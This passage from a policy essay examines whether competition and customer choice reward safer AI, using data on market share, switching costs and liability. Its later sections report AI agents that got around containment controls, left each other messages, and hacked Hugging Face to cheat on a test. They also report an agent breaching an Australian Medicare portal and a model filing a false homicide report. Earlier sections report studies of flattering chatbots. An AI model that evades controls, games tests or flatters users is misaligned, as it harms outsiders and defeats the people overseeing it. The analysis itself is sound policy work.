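The US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million within about a week of the antisemitic posts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same limit. Officials had presumably begun negotiations before the scandal, and a government may have political reasons for its choice that a company would not have. The contract is therefore weak evidence about demand from ordinary businesses, but it shows that a public scandal need not exclude a developer from a major sale.

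Low business use of Grok would not prove Frazier right either. Companies might avoid it because xAI started selling to businesses later, because their existing software works better with another model, or because they dislike Elon Musk. A better test would compare how business use of Grok and of a similar rival changed after a scandal. Suppose 4% of companies use each model before the scandal, and afterward Grok falls to 3% while the rival rises to 5%. The scandal may then have left Grok's share up to 2 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Even so, customers might have been protecting their reputation rather than choosing a better-aligned model, and such customers could still accept a model that cheats at coding as long as the public never hears about it.

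### Approval over months

People who trust consumer choice can reply that a customer's first reaction matters less than whether the customer keeps using the product. A chatbot may win users by flattering them, then lose them when its advice damages a friendship or a career.

Suppose 5% of the people using a flattering model become disillusioned each month and move to an honest one, while 1% of the honest model's users move the other way. The flattering model's share of users settles at about 17%, whatever it was at the start. If 2% move in each direction, it settles at 50%. The long-run outcome therefore depends on whether users learn from experience which model serves them better.

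Some evidence comes from a three-week trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations about personal matters, many involving questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Unlike Cheng's experiments, this trial had a neutral comparison, which the researchers produced by removing flattering language from the chatbot's replies in a second step.

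Throughout the three-week trial, participants with the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the neutral one. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over time. Compared with the neutral group, they became more inclined to seek advice from the chatbot relative to friends and family.

They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they did not spend less time with other people. The difference is small, but it shows that people can keep approving of a chatbot while becoming less satisfied with another part of their lives. An individual would be unlikely to notice such a small change, and even less likely to blame the chatbot, so a developer that asks users every month how satisfied they are with its product could miss this kind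 of harm.

The trial is limited evidence about the market. Participants could not switch chatbots and received a bonus for completing every session, so they may have kept using a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their values with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude endorsed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word, sometimes with instructions on when to send them. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At a rate not far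 below one in 1,000, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of such cases daily.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written for them. One wrote that "it wasn't me", and another wished they had trusted their own intuition. Their regret supports the view that people's considered judgement can differ from their first reaction. But if a user clicks thumbs-up during the conversation and regrets the advice a week later, the developer has still received a positive rating.

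People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and their higher approval does not prove that they liked the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and can supply the reward during training. Although its developer had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the riskier ones higher. Removing thumbs-up ratings from training would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

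A developer could instead ask users to reassess advice weeks later, when they know more about its consequences. This would better measure what they endorse on reflection, though it would still miss harms they do not connect with the model. The developer could also be at a disadvantage when customers compare products only briefly. In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people chose the flattering chatbot after three exchanges. A customer who makes the same choice during a free trial may never find out how well the honest one would have served them over a year.

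## Can new developers enter, and can buyers switch?

A buyer who wants a more honest or safer model can get one only if somebody sells it and switching to it is practical. Frazier doubts that buyers have enough choice, mainly because of OpenAI's size. Researchers disagree about whether such dominance is temporary or whether the economics of AI favours a few large firms in the long run.

### Why the market might concentrate

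Training a frontier model costs a great deal upfront, while answering one more question costs very little, so a developer with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that this pushes the market towards concentration, as do the savings a firm makes by using the same inputs for several products. They worry that the market could tip, with a small lead growing until one firm has most of the customers.

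User data could also widen a developer's lead. A popular chatbot collects more conversations, its developer uses them to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) also examines the layers beneath the chatbot. ChatGPT runs on an OpenAI model, which runs on Microsoft's cloud, which uses chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. A firm that dominates one layer may be able to favour its own products or partners in the next.

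Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that patents and secrecy are unlikely to keep newcomers out for long, because rivals can learn how a model works. But they expect incumbents to keep control of what newcomers need to use that knowledge, chiefly computing power and private data. Newcomers would then mostly build applications on other companies' models, much as app makers depend on Apple and Google. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly argues that incumbents can effectively decide which companies succeed by controlling computing power, data, models and distribution.

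The inputs to AI development are concentrated. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the brief cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

### Is one developer cheaper than several?

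Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a *Minnesota Law Review* essay, that these fears are exaggerated for AI models, though they accept that chips and cloud services look more concentrated. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. They argue that training costs matter only relative to the size of the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are perhaps $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it for users, and $13 billion in annual revenue.

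On these figures, one developer serving everyone would spend $6 billion, while two that each trained a model and split the same customers would spend $7 billion in total. One developer would be cheaper however small the training cost was, provided that each answer cost the same to produce. But the second developer adds only 17% to the total, and buyers could easily gain more than that from having a choice. The market can therefore afford some duplication, which matters more for policy than whether AI meets the strict definition.

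A developer keeps 62 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run the model. A newcomer that spends $1 billion on training therefore needs sales of $1.6 billion, an eighth of the market, to recover it. If a price war cuts the margin to 10 cents, the newcomer needs sales of $10 billion. Low prices therefore help current buyers but can discourage new developers from entering. A newcomer that can train an adequate model for $100 million needs sales of only $1 billion, even at the lower margin.

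A developer's fixed costs exceed the cost of one training run because they also include salaries, failed experiments and often data centres. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose money, but attribute the losses mainly to spending on research and growth rather than to past models that failed to earn back their costs.

### How followers catch up

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that a model slightly behind the best costs far less to train. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance every eight months. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost $500 million after eight months and $125 million after two years.

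At that rate, a follower that waited only six months would still have to pay about $590 million to match the leader, so the rate alone does not support their claim that it could do so cheaply.

Scaling also helps developers behind the leader, because each further improvement in performance takes far more training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). If doubling a model's performance required 1,000 times the compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach about 79% of the leader's performance, and one with a hundredth would reach about 63%.

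DeepSeek is Goldstein and Salib's main example. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million. In late 2024, about 21 months after its release, DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. If the cost had halved every eight months, it would have fallen only to about $16 million, so DeepSeek either found further savings or counted its costs more narrowly. Critics point out that the $5 million leaves out the research needed to design the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for the research again.

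They also doubt that user data gives the leader a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which depends on good practice problems and reliable ways to check the answers. Engineers can build both without having many users. Too much training on users' approval can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Still, a developer that sees where a million programmers get stuck probably has a better idea of which problems to build.

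A model that is nearly as good may also be much less useful for long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, then on a 50-step task where every step must be right, the first succeeds 61% of the time and the second 36%.

Followers also rely partly on access to the leaders' work. For example, they can use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the output of a larger one. Distillation becomes harder if leaders sell their best models only to approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. The OECD warns that selective access could also favour large incumbents in industries such as cloud services, cybersecurity and finance.

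### Near the frontier and at it

The number of language model developers has grown quickly, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026 by the OECD's count. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that the number of developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Most of the newcomers released open-weight models, while the number of closed-model developers stayed roughly the same.

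DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi in China and Mistral in France have all entered with open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones on average, so entry *near* the frontier is clearly possible.

Entry *at* the frontier is much rarer. The OECD also reports that the number of developers on what it calls the economic frontier has risen from 2 to 8 in three years. A model is on this frontier if no other model performs as well or better at a lower price, so a cheap, fairly weak model can qualify. The increase does not mean that eight companies can build the most capable models.

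Newcomers have reached the frontier before. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 and had more money and computing power than any start-up, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model placed it among the top three developers on a popular leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts" can contest the frontier. Few people can spend that much. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

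Frazier finds "faint and flickering" signs of new competition among younger American companies. His examples are Poolside, which has attracted attention for its data centres; Flower AI and Vana, which are developing new kinds of models together; and Protege, which sells training data to start-ups. These companies may make it easier for others to enter the market, but none yet rivals OpenAI as Anthropic does.

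Developers behind the frontier may also struggle to earn enough to reach it. Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence but account for less than 30% of the tokens used. Even a 30% share at a tenth of the price would bring in only about 4% of total spending. A developer in that position needs a wealthy parent company, patient investors or government support to pay for a much larger training run.

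Developers close behind the leaders still limit what the leaders can charge, though more for some tasks than others. Demirer and colleagues find that people mostly use weaker models for translation and role-play but models close to the frontier for programming. In Ramp's data, engineering teams account for most of the spending. Rivals therefore put the least pressure on the leaders in programming, the leaders' most important business.

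Goldstein and Salib do not consider this a problem. They draw on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2025. Aghion and Howitt's theory is that firms innovate most when rivals threaten them but they can still profit for a while from a new product. Goldstein and Salib suggest that about four frontier firms, with followers soon behind them, may be close to ideal. They may be right about effectiveness, but little follows about alignment, because a leading firm may spend its profits on a faster model rather than a safer one.

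### Who has the customers

Frazier puts OpenAI's share of the consumer market at about 60%. Whether this is still right depends on which visits one counts. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports the analytics company Similarweb's estimates of visits through web browsers. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) describes a count by the marketing agency Graphite, which used Similarweb's data to include visits through mobile apps as well.

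| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser visits, October 2025 | 71.8% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Browser visits, September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Browser and app visits, July to September 2026 | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% |

ChatGPT had about 5.9 billion browser visits in September, while EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives more than 61 billion when apps are included. If the two counts are comparable, about 90% of ChatGPT's traffic comes through apps. But Graphite's count may understate the use of Google's AI, since its answers now appear on 62% of American searches without anyone opening Gemini.

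The user survey in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) comes closest to Frazier's figure. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58.2% of respondents and Gemini for 25.4%. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) used another measure and put ChatGPT below half the market in June. "About 60 percent" is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of people who mainly use ChatGPT, but it may greatly understate ChatGPT's share of activity.

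The market is highly concentrated by either traffic measure. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the squares of its firms' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800. The total is about 3,900 using the browser figures for September and about 6,700 using Graphite's.

Most of the browser share that ChatGPT lost over the year went to Gemini and Claude. The combined share of DeepSeek, Grok, Copilot and Perplexity fell from 11.4% to 8.1%. ChatGPT's browser traffic grew slightly, but that of its two main rivals grew much faster. Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* reports that ChatGPT has regained some share since April, when it had 53.7%.

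Claude's rise is weak evidence that some consumers respond to how a company behaves. In February 2026, Anthropic promoted Claude as ad-free just as ChatGPT began showing ads to free users. Weeks later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store. But the publicity may have mattered more than the principles, and people who downloaded Claude did not necessarily leave ChatGPT.

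Business customers have spread their money more widely. On OpenRouter, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models at the end of the year had held only 20% of the market four months earlier. OpenRouter mostly serves software developers who like to compare models, so its users probably switch more readily than most companies.

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of total business spending in 2025 at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. In 2023, OpenAI had 50% and Anthropic 12%. The paper takes these figures from other publications, probably investors' surveys, so they should be trusted less than records of actual use. But like OpenRouter's data, they indicate that OpenAI does not dominate business use as it does consumer use.

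### How many buyers use several providers?

Usage records show that most firms rely mainly on one model, although surveys suggest that most large companies use models from several developers. Demirer and colleagues find that more than half of firms use a single model in any given month, though the share using several rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. At most firms that use several, one model accounts for more than 90% of use, and the others seem to be experiments.

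Both accounts can be true, because a company whose staff have tried Claude, Gemini and GPT may tell a survey that it uses three model families even if it uses one of them for nearly everything. In the records, the data on individual firms seem to come from Microsoft's cloud, which did not sell Claude at the time, so a firm that used GPT through Microsoft and Claude through Amazon would have looked like a customer of one developer. Two of the researchers work at Microsoft and another is affiliated with Amazon.

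The evidence on consumers conflicts even more. In the survey on platform choice, 85.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. But *Dream machine* (2026) reports that for most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT users visited a competitor, and only 9% of consumers paid for more than one subscription. Gemini's rapid growth since then explains some of the difference. Some respondents may also have counted seeing Gemini in Google's other products as using it.

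*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a smaller survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy people, also found that many used several assistants. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude as their main tool, 11 came from ChatGPT. Claude users who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude, perhaps because they were still looking for something better.

When a market relies on customers to reward good behaviour, it helps if people try a second assistant, even if most keep their favourite. Someone who already has both ChatGPT and Gemini on their phone can switch between them without closing an account or learning a new product. The survey suggests that many consumers are in this position, at least with the two largest providers.

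### What keeps buyers where they are

Switching models is often technically easy. OpenRouter lets a software developer reach hundreds of models through one interface, for a fee of about 5%. Yet buyers stay with models that seem worse value. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept its users on OpenRouter. Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and scored 60.4% on a coding test without extended reasoning, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%.

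When Sonnet 3.7 appeared, use of the older Sonnet 3.5 dropped, but use of rival models did not visibly change. Fradkin's possible explanations are that Claude has strengths the test missed, that customers trust the brand, or that coding tools work better with it. Only the last is clearly a switching cost.

Lower prices give buyers only a weak reason to change models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, finds that a model priced 10% lower gets only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. That comparison mixes models of different quality, and the cheaper ones are often worse. Demirer and colleagues compare companies that host the same model, and estimate that a host gains slightly more than 10% in usage when it cuts its price by 10%. This is still a modest response for an identical model, though hosts differ in speed and reliability.

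The rapid progress of the frontier may discourage switching. Suppose a rival's new model is worth $100 a month more to a firm than its current one, but switching costs $500 in rewritten instructions and new tests. If the firm expects its current provider to catch up in seven weeks, the median length of a lead at the frontier, switching gains it only about $160, so it does better to wait. Consistent with this, *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from the same provider.

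By the same calculation, switching is easier to justify when the difference between providers lasts. If the firm valued one provider's consistently safer models at $100 a month, it would recover the $500 in five months. Customers are therefore more likely to switch for a provider's long-term record than for its latest release, if they can see that record.

Individuals face other obstacles to switching. A chatbot that stores years of conversations has a record of the user's job, family and preferences, which a new one would lack. Personalisation therefore makes it harder for users to leave a provider that stops serving them well, although Collina and colleagues found that it could also protect users with different aims. The OECD lists default settings and bundling as further risks. It also expects security concerns to make switching harder as companies connect AI agents to their internal systems,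 because a new agent would need the same access and checks.

### Suppliers, shareholders and rivals

A newcomer needs chips, computing power and a way to reach customers, and often has to buy them from a company with an interest in one of its competitors. Shishene Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the AI industry, describes several such arrangements. The commission found that when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and Amazon invested in Anthropic, each developer committed to spending on its investor's cloud. Smaller cloud companies without billions to invest could not easily compete for that business.

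Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and xAI while selling chips to them and to their rivals. Jing warns that it could favour the companies it partly owns, although no public evidence suggests that it has done so. (She owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft herself.)

Nvidia's temptation to favor a developer it partly owns depends on whether chips are scarce. Suppose it owns 5% of a developer, and another $1 billion of chips would add $3 billion to that developer's value. If Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, it can sell these to the developer instead of a newcomer at the same price, and its stake gains $150 million. If chips are plentiful, the developer can already buy all it wants, so turning the newcomer away would only lose Nvidia the profit on a sale, perhaps $500 million. A shortage makes even a small stake a reason for concern. Jing notes that the Supreme Court has made it hard to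 win a case against a company for refusing to deal, so American courts would offer the newcomer limited help.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed in April 2026 to supply Anthropic with computing power in a deal worth $45 billion. If Anthropic comes to depend on SpaceX, SpaceX could raise prices or provide worse service at a critical moment. It could also learn when Anthropic plans to train new models. Jing also sees an opposite danger, that SpaceX might compete less vigorously because it profits when Anthropic does well. Anthropic's use of Amazon's chips and cloud gives it some protection against pressure from SpaceX, but a small newcomer would rarely have a second supplier of that size.

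Developers are also gaining control over the products customers use to reach their models. SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenAI then announced a plan to end Cursor's access to its models. A programmer who uses Cursor with an OpenAI model would have to give up one or the other. If every coding tool offered only its owner's models, a newcomer would need to build a popular tool as well as a good model. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), Claude Code had 54% of the market for AI programming tools in early 2026, a figure that comes from reports citing Anthropic.

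Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, gives a chip supplier control over an important outlet for new developers. Nvidia has good reason to keep the site open, because demand for chips grows as more people develop models or run their own. But it also makes its own models and could promote them there.

Some of these connections increase choice. Microsoft, long OpenAI's main backer, has agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and has built one of its Copilot products on Anthropic's technology. An investor with shares in two rivals can still sell both companies' products to its customers, though it gains less when either takes business from the other.

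### What public money can do

Frazier proposes helping newcomers by opening government datasets, funding shared research on problems that all developers face, and building public computing centres. His examples of such centres are California's CalCompute project and Empire AI in New York, which would offer researchers and start-ups affordable access.

Public spending on computing is tiny compared with private spending. The five largest technology companies are forecast to spend $660 billion a year, or about $1 billion every 13 hours. A $1 billion public computing centre would therefore not put a start-up on equal terms with Google. Goldstein and Salib add that private investors are investing heavily in AI, including in new companies, so they doubt that state-funded developers would achieve much.

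But $1 billion would also pay for about 200 training runs at the price DeepSeek reported for V3. A model like V3 is no longer close to the frontier, and a current equivalent would probably cost more. A public centre would therefore do more to help developers enter near the frontier than at it. It could help many small developers make specialised models, and let university researchers test the safety of models they could not otherwise afford to run.

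Frazier concedes that public datasets may not match what OpenAI and Meta hold. If Goldstein and Salib are right about reinforcement learning, more text would not help much. A newcomer might benefit more from a public collection of practice problems with reliable answers, perhaps drawn from government agencies' scientific or engineering work.

Shared research looks the most promising of the three for safety. Frazier's model is Sematech, a consortium through which American chipmakers and the federal government jointly funded research from the late 1980s. He would include work on robust alignment techniques. Funding for this work does not have to match private budgets, because every developer can use a published result. The research also makes safeguards cheaper, so developers will adopt them even when customers will pay only a little for safety.

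None of these measures deals with a supplier that favours its own partners or a tool that drops a rival's models. The OECD recommends that governments examine partnerships and acquisitions, and encourage systems that work together. CSET wants open distribution channels and more competition among suppliers of computing power. Azoulay and colleagues would go further and force incumbents to share key inputs, but they expect strong political opposition. They saw more hope in a technology giant giving away its models to weaken rivals, as Meta was then doing. Chinese developers have since taken over much of that role.

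### Are newcomers safer or less safe?

More developers do not necessarily give buyers a wider choice of safety levels. Newcomers may all copy the leaders' capabilities and undercut their prices without offering a safer model.

New developers that have reached the frontier have mixed safety records. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction, and it now has the highest safety grade from the Future of Life Institute. xAI, which entered later, has one of the lowest.

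Most newcomers near the frontier have done worse on safety than established developers. Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all have poor grades in the same index, and open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tests. The grades partly reflect how much a company publishes, and some of the models are less capable of serious harm than frontier models. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

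Newcomers' thin profit margins help explain the pattern. Suppose a newcomer sells a dollar's worth of answers that cost 90 cents to produce, and guardrails account for a tenth of that cost. Dropping them would save 9 cents and nearly double the profit, from 10 cents to 19. A frontier developer that makes 62 cents on each dollar of sales has much less need to save 9 cents.

A newcomer could be safer than the leaders if enough customers would pay for it. Some business-focused developers have high transparency scores, which suggests that careful conduct may already be profitable for companies away from the frontier. But a newcomer that wants to be both safer and as capable as the leaders has to raise billions of dollars and spend part of it on safety work that its rivals can skip. Anthropic did this with money from Amazon and other large investors, when the frontier was much cheaper to reach.

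## Who pays when a model harms outsiders?

Competing developers gain by skipping safety work only as long as they lose little when their models fail. If a model fails a customer, the customer can demand a refund or leave. But in 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into the systems of organisations uninvolved in the agents' work. Those organisations could not punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere unless they were also customers.

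### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's controls were supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got around the controls and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing open-weight models, to try to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

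The direct damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, which were apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face still had to contain the attack and reconstruct about 17,000 actions. Commercial AI tools blocked its requests for help because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack, so the company used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

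OpenAI could have acted earlier, because one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI later asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the attack from 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI for an account of the earlier weeks, when the company missed the warnings.

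Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for research on cyber defence, and for complete records of what the agents did. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either demand when *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) described them. A week later, Delangue would say only that the two companies were having good talks. According to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he did not want to sue, and said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long court battles with the largest AI developers. Nvidia, which has since bought Hugging Face, could afford a lawsuit but has little reason to start one, because it owns shares in OpenAI and sells it chips.

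### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, broke into an Australian government portal in June. The portal holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents, released by a minister in November, that show how slowly news of the breach reached the Australian government. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. Four weeks later, the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email about a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

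| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew whom its agents had hacked | 20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | by 21 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | late September |
| Days from break-in to notification | 9 or 10 | 83 |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He apologised and called the response "not good enough". OpenAI has since become faster, telling the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

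Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI told it. Liability is much weaker when victims don't know that they were harmed or who harmed them. In the earlier example, a developer expected to pay $1.25 for every $5 of harm. If only one victim in five finds out which developer was responsible, the expected payment falls to 25 cents.

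Victims may also prefer to stay silent. After the email arrived, Services Australia's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. An organisation that keeps quiet about its own weak security also protects the reputation of the developer that exploited that weakness.

### Anthropic, Meta and the incidents nobody has heard of

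OpenAI's admission in July prompted Anthropic to check more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic made its findings public by early August. It might have discovered them much later without OpenAI's accident.

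According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), an Anthropic model also sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic disclosed this months later. People in Philadelphia could not have avoided this by choosing a different chatbot.

Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Meta blamed Irregular, the outside firm running the test, for accidentally leaving the model with internet access. If the victim sued, Meta and Irregular could each argue that the other should pay. Neither Meta nor Anthropic is publicly known to have compensated anyone.

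By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents by mid-November. Not every loss of control was a successful attack, and one incident can affect several organisations. If the allegation is true, a customer judging OpenAI by its safety record could have seen only about a third of the losses of control.

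### Sales after the incidents

Anthropic's revenue kept growing after it disclosed the hacks. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth slowed from nearly 150% to 45%.

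The slowdown began in the quarter when Anthropic disclosed the hacks, but Mowshowitz attributes it mainly to the quality of the company's models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, which was responsible for the summer's most notorious incident. ChatGPT's share of browser visits also rose between April and September. If customers were punishing developers for hacking outsiders, the effect was too small to outweigh their views of the products.

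Other signs of Anthropic's commercial health are weak evidence of how customers reacted to the incidents. When it filed to sell shares in October, more than 1,900 customers had each paid it at least $1 million over the past year, nearly double the number in April, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. But that count would still include a company that had spent $1 million by June and left in August. Anthropic also agreed or amended several contracts between May and October to buy computing power from SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion in total. Those contracts show that a supplier was willing to keep selling to Anthropic, but they don't show whether customers were concerned.

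The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic might sell shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. This estimate and the third-quarter revenue come from press reports, not from the October filing, so they are less reliable than the first-half figures.

The incidents may have cost these companies revenue even though they kept growing, because nobody knows how fast they would have grown otherwise. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have risen 50% without the incidents, instead of 45%, the incidents cost it about $580 million that quarter. Its accounts would not show that loss, because the quarter would still be a record. A comparison with a similar developer that had no incidents would help, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed intrusions within a few months of one another.

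### Why informed customers would not be enough

Even if every customer had known everything about these incidents, most would have had little reason to leave, because the damage fell on somebody else. The same problem arose with the $6 safeguard described earlier.

Suppose a developer has a million customers, and its careless testing causes $50 million of damage to outsiders each year. Each customer gets $10 a year more value from its model than from the next best one. If the developer becomes more careful in proportion to the customers it loses, each customer who leaves prevents $50 of damage a year. If they all left, they would give up $10 million of value to prevent $50 million of harm, so society would be better off. But each customer who leaves loses $10 and gains nothing himself. He will leave only if he values preventing a dollar of harm to strangers at 20 cents or more. If the model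 were worth $100 a year more to him than the next best one, he would have to care twice as much about strangers' money as about his own.

Customers were even less able to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was built for OpenAI's internal research and was never for sale. A hospital could have tested every available version of GPT without learning how OpenAI contained this one. Customers may even have benefited from the tests, since OpenAI uses them to decide which safeguards its products need, while Hugging Face bore the risk.

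### Harm that exceeds the value of the company

A catastrophe would harm customers too, so they have a selfish reason to want developers to prevent one. But an individual's choice of chatbot has almost no effect on the risk. Suppose a developer with 100 million customers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone, and losing them all would eliminate this risk. Each customer who leaves then reduces the risk by about one in ten billion. That reduction is worth only a tenth of a cent even to a customer who values his life at $10 million. Moving to an equally dangerous competitor wouldn't reduce the risk at all.

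The owners of a developer worth $1.5 trillion can lose far more than the owners of the one with $10 billion in assets in the earlier liability example, so a high valuation gives shareholders a reason to be careful. But if a pandemic caused $15 trillion of damage, they could lose at most a tenth of that. A small developer of open-weight models has less to lose and could do as much harm.

Companies also learn from lost sales only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the damage is irreversible. Smaller incidents can give an early warning, and OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Whether other developers can learn from them depends on how much the responsible company publishes.

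### Investigations and lawsuits

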